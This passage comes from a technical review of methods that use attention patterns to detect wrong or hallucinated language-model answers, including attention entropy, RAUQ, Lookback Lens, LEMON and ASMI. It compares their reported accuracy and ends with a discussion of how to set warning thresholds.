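Van Dijk compared the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence within each answer. Wrong answers had higher values at all three, and the gap was widest at the 99th. The most sharply peaked attention was therefore more common in wrong answers, the opposite of what one would expect if doubt makes attention flat. This fits van Dijk's other suggestion, that false answers come with attention concentrated on misleading tokens. But if wrong answers can come with either flat or peaked attention, the hypothesis is hard to refute.

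These extreme peaks also predict wrong answers less well than the average does. When the classifier used each head's highest divergence in an answer instead of its mean, AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.795. A wrong answer could have flatter attention than a right one at most steps but a few much sharper peaks, so showing the user the average flatness might give the opposite warning from showing the sharpest peak.

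Answer length may contribute to the peaks. In van Dijk's length check, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.36 when longer answers were counted as more likely to be right. Counting them as more likely to be wrong gives 0.64, a modest signal. This is too weak to account for the classifier's 0.835, but the highest possible divergence, log *T*, rises with answer length, so length could explain part of the excess of extreme values.

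Van Dijk reports that named entities, such as people and places, made up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence, and concludes that the signal is concentrated on factual words. But named entities made up 67% of all 1,445 words in the analysis, and the most extreme 1% is only about 15 words, too few to show that the difference is real.

#### Unstable heads

The classifier performed about as well without the 50 heads with the largest weights, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.858 before their removal. The small rise means little, because van Dijk reports 0.835, 0.858 and 0.871 in different experiments for what appears to be the same setup. The result does show that many heads carry overlapping information.

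No head was selected on all four datasets. The most widely used one, in Mistral's last layer, was useful on three. When several heads carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the others almost arbitrarily, so some of this instability comes from the method. No head position was selected in all three models either, but this is less surprising because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. A developer therefore could not take a list of "doubt heads" from one model or task and use it for another. Van Dijk did not test the classifier on datasets other than the one it was trained on. The similar classifier built by Ostmeier and colleagues lost its advantage on such datasets.

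### Uneven attention in mathematics

More and Pawar used small Qwen2.5 models to look for signs of failure in worked solutions to mathematics problems. They expected attention entropy to vary more across layers when the reasoning went wrong. They compared a classifier using four attention measures with one using the entropy and probability of the output.

| Problems | Model size | Output measures | Attention measures | Gain |
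|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 billion | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 1.5 billion | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 3 billion | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The largest gain comes from the condition with the weakest output measures, which included only 254 problems. The very small *p*-values that More and Pawar report appear to come from 50 overlapping splits of the same problems. If so, they make the result look more certain than it is.

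More and Pawar describe their measure of variation across layers as zero-shot, meaning it works without training examples. But they tested it only inside a trained classifier, together with mean entropy, maximum entropy and a measure of attention confidence, so the results don't show how well it works alone or how much of the gain it provides.

In the classifier for the 3-billion-parameter model, a higher maximum attention entropy lowered a solution's predicted chance of success, while a higher mean raised it. If two solutions had the same maximum, the classifier favoured the one with flatter attention overall. This could mean that a sudden spike in entropy is a bad sign and generally broad attention is not. However, regression often gives opposite signs to two closely related measures, even when neither sign means much by itself. Longer solutions also have more chances to reach a high maximum,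 and More and Pawar report no control for length.

### Conflicting results for the same models

Other methods treat an attention map as a graph whose points are tokens and whose links are attention weights. LapEigvals, by Binkowski and colleagues, summarises each head's graph by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are the entries on its diagonal. Each eigenvalue is a token's total link weight minus the weight it puts on itself. LapEigvals therefore measures something related to flatness but different from it. TOHA, by Bazarova and colleagues, measures how far the structure of attention separates the answer from the prompt. In the figures that van Dijk copied, LapEigvals reached an AUROC of 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.829 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, and TOHA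 reached 0.71 on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B.

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) reran LapEigvals on four models and two sets of short factual questions, and found AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. They criticise the method because its eigenvalues reflect many properties of a graph at once and its best version needs 100 eigenvalues per head, which short answers may not provide. They also object that TOHA may miss cases where the answer is strongly linked to irrelevant parts of the prompt.

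Their own classifier uses each head's attention entropy, along with measures of how much weight tokens give to other tokens rather than to themselves. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.85, and it beat LapEigvals in nearly every comparison. Adding entropy to the other measures raised AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.017, so flatness added little to what they already captured.

Jalilifard and colleagues found that the way attention changes in wrong answers depends on the model. Wrong answers came with flatter attention in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but with no noticeable change in entropy in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. In most heads of the latter two models, tokens put more weight on themselves in wrong answers, while Llama and Mistral tended to show the opposite.

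This conflicts with the results for HeadEntropy. Llama-3.1-8B shows the clearest link between flat attention and errors in one paper and a weakened link in the other. Qwen3-32B shows hardly any link in one paper, but HeadEntropy was the best untrained score for it in the other. Jalilifard and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning may weaken the signal in Qwen3-32B, but Ostmeier and colleagues report their strongest results, AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82, for models that reason before answering.

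Differences in the measurements might explain some of this. Jalilifard and colleagues define a head's entropy over its entire attention map, so it is roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens plus the average entropy per token. Going from 100 tokens to 150 adds 0.41 nats even if the average per token doesn't change. They describe their measures as independent of response length, but only the number of measures stays the same as length changes. If Llama and Mistral gave longer wrong answers and the other two models did not, length could explain the apparent difference between models.

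The marking method could also affect the results. On most of their datasets, Ostmeier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Llama's answers on HotpotQA averaged 48 tokens, compared with 8 for Qwen3-8B, so some may have been right but too wordy to match. Jalilifard and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark answers, and in a manual check of 100 prompts, its marking was right 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the model.

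*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that a hallucination detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how answers are marked. Many tests use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and treat a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "1931", the answer "The museum first opened its doors in 1931" scores 0.22 and counts as wrong. For Mistral-7B on one set of questions, a measure based on token probability had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE marking but only 0.584 when a language model judged the answers. Simple rules based on answer length also did about as well as some elaborate detectors. The experiments did not include attention entropy, but ROUGE marking could inflate the measured accuracy of any score that rises with answer length.

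### Answers supplied by a benchmark

Flat attention gave its highest AUROCs in an experiment where the models read answers instead of writing them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. For most questions, the benchmark supplied one true and one false answer. Each model read the question and one answer, and Aiersilan measured the entropy of attention from the answer's last token, averaged over all heads in a layer.

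| Dataset | Supporting passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER | No | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Simple facts | No | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

Each figure is the best of three layers, so it is somewhat inflated. On HaluEval, the first layer was always the best, and false answers had flatter attention there. Aiersilan explains that when the answer is true, a supporting passage gives the model something specific to attend to. Without a passage, the entropies of true and false answers overlapped heavily.

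The explanation is plausible, but the first layer may only be matching words. A token's representation there contains little beyond the token itself and its position, so a head can hardly compare the meanings of an answer and a passage, though it could still find a word that appears in both. If the passage contains "1931" and the true answer ends in "1931", attention can peak on the match, whereas a false answer that ends in a word missing from the passage would have no match. A simple text search might then work as well as attention entropy, and both would miss a wrong answer copied from elsewhere in the passage.

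Answer format is another possible cause, since Aiersilan reports no control for answer length. If the false answers in HaluEval are longer, the extra tokens alone would change entropy only slightly, because adding 10 tokens to a text of 150 raises the maximum possible entropy by 0.06 nats. But if the false answers are more often full sentences, the last token may be a full stop instead of a name or number, and a first-layer head's attention could be very different for the two.

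Answers in ready-made pairs can differ greatly in length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs in a benchmark about financial documents and found that false answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. A detector could perform well on these pairs using length alone.

Results for supplied answers don't necessarily carry over to a model's own answers. A supplied false answer may be one the tested model would never give, and it might stand out for that reason. In the same experiment, methods based on disagreement between repeated samples performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.54. Aiersilan attributes this to the setup, in which the samples depended only on the question, not on the supplied answer.

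Attention is not generally a better signal of correctness when the model is given a supporting passage. HeadEntropy did worse on HotpotQA, which supplies passages containing the answer, than on trivia, medical questions or mathematics, which came without passages. Van Dijk also found lower AUROCs on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages, so a right answer may require attention to be spread across them.

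### Attention over images

Models that describe images can mention objects that aren't there. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, found that attention tends to be flatter when a model names an invented object, provided the attention weights for each type of object are added up before entropy is computed. Without this step, attention spread evenly over a large sofa looks flat even though it all falls on one object, because the sofa covers many image tokens. Combined with the total attention to the image, this measure gave AUROCs of 0.766 and 0.757 on two versions of the LLaVA-1.5 model, slightly above the best rival method.

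They also adjusted attention as the smaller model wrote, making stronger changes to heads with flatter attention. The share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 47.9% to 24.2%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1% to 68.2%. This suggests that attention contributes to the errors. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because the adjustment also changed which parts of the image received attention.

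### Conditions for reading flat attention as doubt

The direction of the signal in text models varies with the model, the measure and the source of the answers.

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Attention in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | The tested models | Flatter on average over all heads |
| Jalilifard and colleagues, Llama and Mistral | The tested models | Flatter |
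| Jalilifard and colleagues, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B | The tested models | No clear change in flatness |
| van Dijk | The tested models | More extreme peaks |
| More and Pawar | The tested models | Higher maximum entropy, but lower mean entropy for a given maximum |
| Aiersilan, with a passage | The benchmark | Flatter in the first layer |
| Aiersilan, without a passage | The benchmark | Little consistent difference |

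For answers that models wrote themselves, flat attention has been a warning sign mainly when averaged over many tokens and heads, and even then not in every model. A developer would therefore have to check whether flat attention accompanies wrong answers, using marked answers from the exact model in use, and repeat the check after each update. The check should compare right and wrong answers of similar length, because several of these scores rise with the number of tokens. It should also include the kinds of questions users ask. A fixed average over heads transferred between datasets about as well as a trained classifier, but neither reached the AUROC that the classifier had on familiar questions.

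## Signals based on where attention goes

Unlike scores for flatness or divergence, which don't depend on which token receives the weight, some signals measure how much attention goes to particular tokens, such as the previous word or the words of a supplied document. Researchers must decide in advance which tokens matter, and they have made quite different choices.

### Attention to the previous token

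Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, looked at how much attention weight each new token puts on the previous one. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The model's answer mentioned a falcon, but the right answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most heads put little weight on the previous token throughout the answer. Head 25 generally put a fairly large weight on it, but much less at "falcon".

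They suggest that this weight reflects how naturally a token follows from the one before, and that a model relies more on general expectations when it makes something up. A simpler possibility is that the head attends less to the previous token at any name or number, right or wrong. "Falcon" is the word that carries the new information, and in their other examples the weight also drops at words such as "Japan" and "Mozart" and at invented numbers. Comparing whole answers is a better test. The head with the largest average weight on the previous token gave more weight to it in correct answers than in incorrect ones, but averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid the difference.

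Their method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), therefore picks one head per layer, the one that gives the previous token the most weight, averaged over the answer, and it needs no marked answers to do so. The choice is also fairly stable. In 11 of the 13 layers they used, the most frequently chosen head was the same for translation as for questions about a passage.

RAUQ then gives each token a confidence *c<sub>i</sub>*:

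*c<sub>i</sub>* = α *p<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − α) *a<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i−1</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the token's probability, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight that the chosen head puts on the previous token, and *c<sub>i−1</sub>* is the previous token's confidence. The constant α sets the balance between the token's probability and the product of *a<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>i−1</sub>*. The first token's confidence is its probability. Suppose α is 0.2, the token has a probability of 0.3, and the previous confidence was 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.8, the new confidence is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.636. With a weight of 0.2, it is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.204.

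The formula lowers a token's confidence when confidence in the previous token is low, because a model can assign a high probability to a token that merely continues an earlier mistake. If the previous confidence was only 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.95 and an attention weight of 0.8 on the previous token gets a confidence of 0.318. If that weight falls to 0.2, the confidence drops to 0.222. More attention to the previous token therefore raises confidence even when that token is doubtful, although relying less on a doubtful token might be expected to help.

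RAUQ scores a whole answer by averaging −log *c<sub>i</sub>* over the answer's tokens in each layer and taking the highest average among the middle layers. If α were 1, the score would not depend on attention and would equal the average of −log *p<sub>i</sub>*, so ordinary token probability is the natural baseline.

#### The prediction rejection ratio

Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly report the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. It measures how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards the most doubtful ones. Agnimo and colleagues define it as

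PRR = (*A*<sub>score</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>) / (*A*<sub>perfect</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>)

where each *A* is the area under a curve of the remaining answers' average quality, as the system discards more and more of them. The three curves come from discarding answers by the score, at random, and in the best possible order.

Suppose two of four answers are wrong. Discarding two answers at random, one after the other, leaves accuracy at 50% on average. Discarding them by a perfect score removes both wrong answers and raises accuracy to 67% and then 100%, which is 17 and then 50 points above random. If a score instead removes a wrong answer first and a right one second, the gains are 17 points and then 0. Its PRR over these two steps is its total gain divided by the perfect score's total, which is 17/67, or about 0.25. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative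 value is worse. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is graded rather than marked right or wrong, so it suits summaries and translations. Vazhentsev and colleagues count only the gains from discarding up to half of the answers, because withholding more would be impractical for most products.

#### Results on twelve datasets

The main test used twelve datasets (seven of questions, three of summaries and two of translations) and automatic measures of quality. The table gives each model's average PRR over all twelve. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning. Attention Score, an earlier method by Sriramanan and colleagues, uses only attention weights.

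| Score | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Token probability, averaged over the answer | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |
| Attention Score | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |

RAUQ had the highest average of all the methods for each model. Its lead over averaged token probability ranged from 0.004 to 0.043. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.716 and 0.710. RAUQ did especially well on translation, but on TruthfulQA, the source of the falcon question, its PRR for Qwen was −0.020, compared with 0.156 for averaged token probability.

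Other researchers have found RAUQ less impressive. *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, reports an AUROC of only 0.588 for RAUQ with Qwen3-4B on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about supplied passages. A classifier trained on the model's internal signals reached 0.879. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators, including RAUQ and Attention Score, and found that the ranking changed substantially across datasets and models.

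#### How much attention adds

Attention alone accounts for only a small part of RAUQ's score. For Llama-3.1 8B, Attention Score averaged 0.069. Counting only tokens in the answer raised this to 0.101, and using RAUQ's choice of head raised it to 0.144. Full RAUQ, which adds token probabilities and the recurrence, reached 0.413.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed the attention weight from RAUQ's formula, and the average fell from 0.413 to 0.330. This drop overstates the value of attention, because the formula without the weight counts the previous confidence four times as heavily as the current token's probability, and so scores worse than token probability alone (0.370). Together, attention and the recurrence add 0.043 over token probability alone.

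Even this gain is uncertain. In two other experiments that appear to use the same model and settings, RAUQ's average was lower, at 0.388 and 0.395. The drop came mainly from one set of news summaries, where its PRR was 0.157 and 0.189 instead of 0.452. The baselines might also have changed, but the paper doesn't report them for those runs.

The falcon example suggests looking for sudden drops, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tried subtracting a running average from each attention weight. This did about as well as the original method on questions but worse on average over all twelve datasets. The useful signal seems to be a generally low weight rather than a sudden drop. They also replaced the attention weights with a score based on gradients, and the average PRR over seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. They see this as encouraging for models without standard attention. It also means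 that attention weights are not special as a source of this signal.

Most people use instruction-tuned models. For these, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9, which gives attention a weight of only 0.1. In the worked example, lowering the attention weight from 0.8 to 0.2 would then reduce the confidence from 0.342 to 0.288, a much smaller drop than before. They also replaced token probability with a measure based on the entropy of the output distribution. This version of RAUQ averaged 0.379 across Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.365 for the entropy alone.

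Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* that the entropy version of RAUQ generally did better than the original. They concluded that RAUQ owes its success to entropy rather than attention. That conclusion is a little too strong, since both versions contain the attention term, but it agrees with the other evidence that most of the uncertainty signal comes from the output distribution.

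Summaries are a surprising exception. Attention Score had the highest PRR of any method on them for both instruction-tuned models, at 0.321 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.230 for Llama. The score includes attention within the prompt, so it may partly reflect which documents are hard to summarise.

#### Errors that RAUQ misses

Vazhentsev and colleagues checked the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest doubt scores and the 20 with the lowest. Of the most doubtful answers, 95% were wrong, but so were half of the least doubtful. Most of these undetected errors were common misconceptions. Such claims presumably appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can repeat them with high probability and ordinary attention. TruthfulQA is designed to test misconceptions, so these errors are probably less common on other questions. Still, people who share a misconception are unlikely to notice the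 mistake without a warning.

### Attention to a supplied document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied answers that should rely on a document in the prompt. They expected unsupported claims when a model attends less to the document and more to its own answer so far. For each head and step, they calculated a lookback ratio:

ratio = *A*<sub>supplied</sub> / (*A*<sub>supplied</sub> + *A*<sub>answer</sub>)

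*A*<sub>supplied</sub> is the average attention weight per token on the supplied text, and *A*<sub>answer</sub> is the average per token on the answer so far. Because these are averages, a head that attends equally to every token has a ratio of 0.5, however long the document is.

Attention sinks can distort this ratio. Suppose the supplied text has 100 tokens and the answer has 10 so far. If the first token of the supplied text is a sink with a weight of 0.80 and the other 109 tokens share the rest equally, the ratio is 0.84, even though the head gives no extra weight to the text's content.

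Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions about passages. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its judgments agreed with people's in 97% of 70 sampled summaries. They then used logistic regression to combine the ratios of all 1,024 heads. In one test, the classifier received spans that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported. In the other, it judged stretches of eight tokens without knowing where an error began or ended. The table gives AUROC.

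| Trained on | Tested on | Passages already separated | Stretches of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |

In a live product, nobody would know in advance which passages to check, so the last column is more realistic. There, the classifier works well on a familiar task but is much weaker on a new one. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states dropped even more, from 0.95 or above to below 0.60.

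More attention to the document counted in favour of the answer in some heads and against it in others, so the simple idea behind the ratio is only partly right. When Chuang and colleagues kept only 100 heads and moved from questions to summaries, the AUROC was 0.828 with both kinds of head, 0.754 with only the first kind and 0.744 with only the second. They suggest that the second kind helps keep the answer consistent with itself. A warning that the model "barely looked at your document" could therefore be false for many of the heads used to produce it.

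#### Later tests of Lookback Lens

Later work confirms how much the classifier depends on its training data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, its PRR averaged 0.495 over ten datasets, higher than RAUQ's 0.432. When they trained it on all the datasets except the one being tested, its average fell to 0.166. The method in *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2025), a trained forerunner of RAUQ that combines attention with token probability, fell from 0.538 to 0.220.

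*AggTruth* (2025) also reports a substantial drop for Lookback Lens on summaries, and notes that the Lookback Lens code is hard to adapt to models other than Llama-2. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) tested Lookback Lens on single-token answers, where it did poorly and the highest output probability was competitive. Its poor performance is unsurprising because a one-token answer has no earlier answer text to compare with the document.

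Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), classifiers trained on attention features beat the best measure that didn't use attention by 0.05 and 0.13 PRR on recordings like those in the training data. On noisy conversations with overlapping speakers, measures of output uncertainty worked better.

#### Transfer between models

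Chuang and colleagues also moved their classifier from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 attention heads instead of 1,024. They ran both models on the same text to fit a linear map between the two sets of heads. When tested on questions, with passages already separated, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a classifier trained on the larger model.

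*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The head in one position had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

LEMON is a neural network that takes attention maps as input and gives the same result however the heads within a layer are numbered. After training on marked answers from several models, it can be applied to a new one without further training. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points in tests on new models. LEMON could spare developers from marking new answers for every model. However, it also uses token probabilities, so its results don't measure the value of attention alone.

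### Attention as a guide to the reasoning

Token probability has another problem when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the museum's opening and its move. The model writes "1974 − 1931 = 43" and gives "43" a probability of 0.99. The 0.99 applies only if the dates are right. If the model gave "1931" a probability of only 0.6, its confidence in the whole calculation would be roughly 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.59.

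A method called Attention Chain, or UQAC, estimates the probability of a model's answer from a few tokens selected using attention. In principle, the estimate should sum the answer's probability over every line of reasoning the model might have written, but there are far too many. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens wouldn't work either, because most of them are wording that doesn't affect the result. UQAC starts from the answer, finds the earlier tokens with the most influence according to the attention weights, and repeats this from those tokens until it reaches the question. It then filters the list further and calculates the estimate from the tokens that remain.

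*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested Attention Chain on competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about cause and effect (CLadder). The table gives calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, CLadder | Gemma3-12B, MATH | Gemma3-12B, CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
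| Attention Chain | 10.1 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Average token probability | 14.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Agreement between samples | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 15.3 |

Attention Chain was better calibrated than both alternatives in every column. On a second measure, which very heavily penalises extreme confidence in the wrong direction, it did worse than the average token probability in three of the four cases. On CLadder with Qwen3-8B, its penalty was 2.27, compared with 0.55 for the average token probability. Its confidence values are therefore closer to the truth on average, but some are probably badly wrong.

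Here attention only selects the tokens, and the uncertainty estimate comes from their probabilities. This relies less on attention than reading confidence from the weights does. It still assumes that large weights mark the steps the answer depends on, which is only partly true.

### Switching heads off

Kim and colleagues avoid that assumption by intervening in the model. Their method, ASMI (Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information), looks for confident answers that depend on only a few attention heads. The idea is that a well-supported answer should survive the loss of some heads because others carry the same information.

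The model first writes its answer as usual. ASMI then switches off each attention head in one layer, about 60% of the way through the model, with a probability of 0.15. In the models tested, which have 32 heads per layer, this removes about five heads. Switching off a head removes its output but leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged. ASMI repeats this 40 times with different random choices, each time recording the output distribution at every token of the original answer.

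The score at each token is the mutual information between the choice of heads and the next token:

MI = *H*(average of the 40 distributions) − average of their 40 entropies

Suppose half of the runs give "1931" a probability of 1 and the other half give "1974" a probability of 1. Each distribution has an entropy of 0, but their average is evenly split, so MI is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If every run instead split its probability evenly between the two years, the model would still be unsure, but MI would be 0 because switching heads off would make no difference. ASMI also reduces the score when the competing tokens have similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

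#### Confident but fragile answers

Kim and colleagues tested ASMI on three sets of questions that came with a text and one set of trivia questions that did not. On simple questions about short stories (BabiQA), 31% of Qwen3-4B's confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of its confident and robust ones. In some of the wrong cases, most runs repeated the wrong answer, "bedroom", while a minority favoured the correct one, "garden".

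They then took the most probable half of the answers and discarded the more doubtful half of those, as measured by either ASMI or the entropy of the output distribution. The table shows how often the remaining answers were wrong.

| Questions | Before discarding | After discarding by ASMI | After discarding by output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA, with text | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA, with text | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
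| TriviaQA, from memory | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

These reductions are useful when the model has text to work from, though by that point the system has withheld three quarters of its answers. On trivia, output entropy did slightly better. Kim and colleagues had predicted this difference because they expect attention heads to carry information from the supplied text, while facts recalled from training come mostly from the feed-forward networks.

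ASMI adds little outside the group of confident answers. The part of the ASMI score that answer probability and output entropy could not predict detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six tests with supplied text. Adding ASMI to a general rule based on those two measures did not improve the choice of which answers to keep. The best version of ASMI matched or beat the strongest alternative in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset with supplied text, but its lead was statistically clear in only three.

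It can also fail completely. On BabiQA with Llama-2-7B, switching off heads barely changed the output, so right and wrong answers looked equally robust. Kim and colleagues tested only base models and leave instruction-tuned ones for future work.

### Computing cost

The table shows how much time each signal adds per answer. Kim and colleagues timed ASMI and semantic entropy on two datasets, CoQA and SQuAD. The percentages compare these times with those for token probability.

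| Signal | Added time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.3% | Vazhentsev and colleagues |
| LEMON | Less than 8% | Bar-Shalom and colleagues |
| ASMI | 53% on CoQA, 231% on SQuAD | Kim and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | 111% on CoQA, 188% on SQuAD | Kim and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | 450% | Vazhentsev and colleagues |

RAUQ raised the average time per answer from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds, while semantic entropy raised it to 6.40 seconds. The time semantic entropy adds depends on the model, the task and how the system runs its samples. ASMI compares best on long inputs with short answers, because it generates no extra text.

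Lookback Lens adds almost no running time, but Chuang and colleagues needed 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples to train it. Methods that analyse the whole attention map can also need too much memory, because a 10,000-token context has about 50 million attention weights per head, or 51 billion for a model with 1,024 heads. RAUQ needs only one weight per head for each answer token. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that attention-based detection could not process 14% to 22% of the responses in its benchmark because the contexts were too long.

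### Which signal fits in one true sentence

The makers of a product that shows users any of these signals should be able to explain in a sentence what the signal means. RAUQ is difficult to explain because its score mixes token probability, attention to the previous token and earlier confidence. The score also can't be read as a percentage. With α at 0.2, confidence would sink towards 0.56 even if every token had a probability of 1 and an attention weight of 0.8. After suitable tests, a product could truthfully display "Answers with scores like this were wrong more often than usual", but that could describe any score that predicts errors, including the length of the answer.

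Attention Chain would allow a more specific message, such as "The model was unsure about 1931, a date that appears in this calculation." The first part follows from the token's probability and the second from the text, so the message would be true even if attention had selected the date for a bad reason. It also gives the user a date to check.

ASMI comes closest to supporting a plain statement about the whole answer: "When we switched off small parts of the model, a different answer became more likely." For this to be true, the system would have to confirm that another token had overtaken the original and that the new token changed the meaning. Mutual information can rise without another token overtaking the original. The statement would describe an experiment on the model without interpreting its attention weights. Kim and colleagues' results support using ASMI as a warning only when the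 answer should come from supplied text.

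## From a score to a warning

Each score described so far ranks answers by how doubtful they are. To turn a score into a warning, a developer has to choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. AUROC doesn't show where to put the threshold, because it depends only on the ranking.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects answers marked right or wrong, sets a target, such as catching 60% of the wrong ones, and picks a threshold that meets it. The finished product may still miss the target because its users ask different kinds of questions or because the score is too sensitive. The paper examined 19 methods and, according to Agnimo and colleagues, found most of them sensitive to the choice of threshold.

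The right cut-off for a warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does *C* times as much harm as an unnecessary check, the product minimizes expected harm by flagging every answer whose chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + *C*). If a missed error is nine times as bad, as it easily could be for a medicine dose, the product should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. This rule needs real probabilities, which a raw attention score doesn't provide.

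Aiersilan used a rule that works with raw scores. It picks the threshold with the highest Youden's *J*, which is the share of wrong answers caught minus the share of right answers flagged. *J* doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. With Llama-3.1-8B and a supporting passage, attention entropy classified 86% of answers correctly at this threshold. About half of the answers in Aiersilan's tests were wrong, so if the threshold caught 86% of the wrong answers and flagged 14% of the right ones, about 86% of the flagged answers would be wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong, that share would fall to 41%.

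### What a flag means at different error rates

A flag that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78 if the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the flag appears on 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only a quarter of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 760 unflagged answers, 40 (5.3%) are wrong. A reader who sees the flag should conclude that the answer is more doubtful than usual but still probably right, and a "probably wrong" label would be false for three-quarters of flagged answers.

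If 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the flag appears on 180 wrong answers and 140 right ones, so 56% of flagged answers are wrong. But 120 of the 680 unflagged answers are also wrong, so a reader who took a missing flag as approval would be misled 17.6% of the time. That is higher than the error rate for all answers in the first case.

In both cases the flag multiplies the odds of an error by 3 (60% divided by 20%), and its absence halves them (40% divided by 80%). How likely the reader should then consider an error also depends on the odds beforehand. The same person could meet both cases by asking about a well-known topic and then an obscure one.

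Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other. The table uses the same normal distributions throughout.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Flags | Flags deserved | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 5% | 74 | 39% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% | 240 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% | 607 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 29% | 5% | 122 | 71% | 24% |
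| 300 | 60% | 20% | 320 | 56% | 18% |
| 300 | 90% | 57% | 672 | 40% | 9% |

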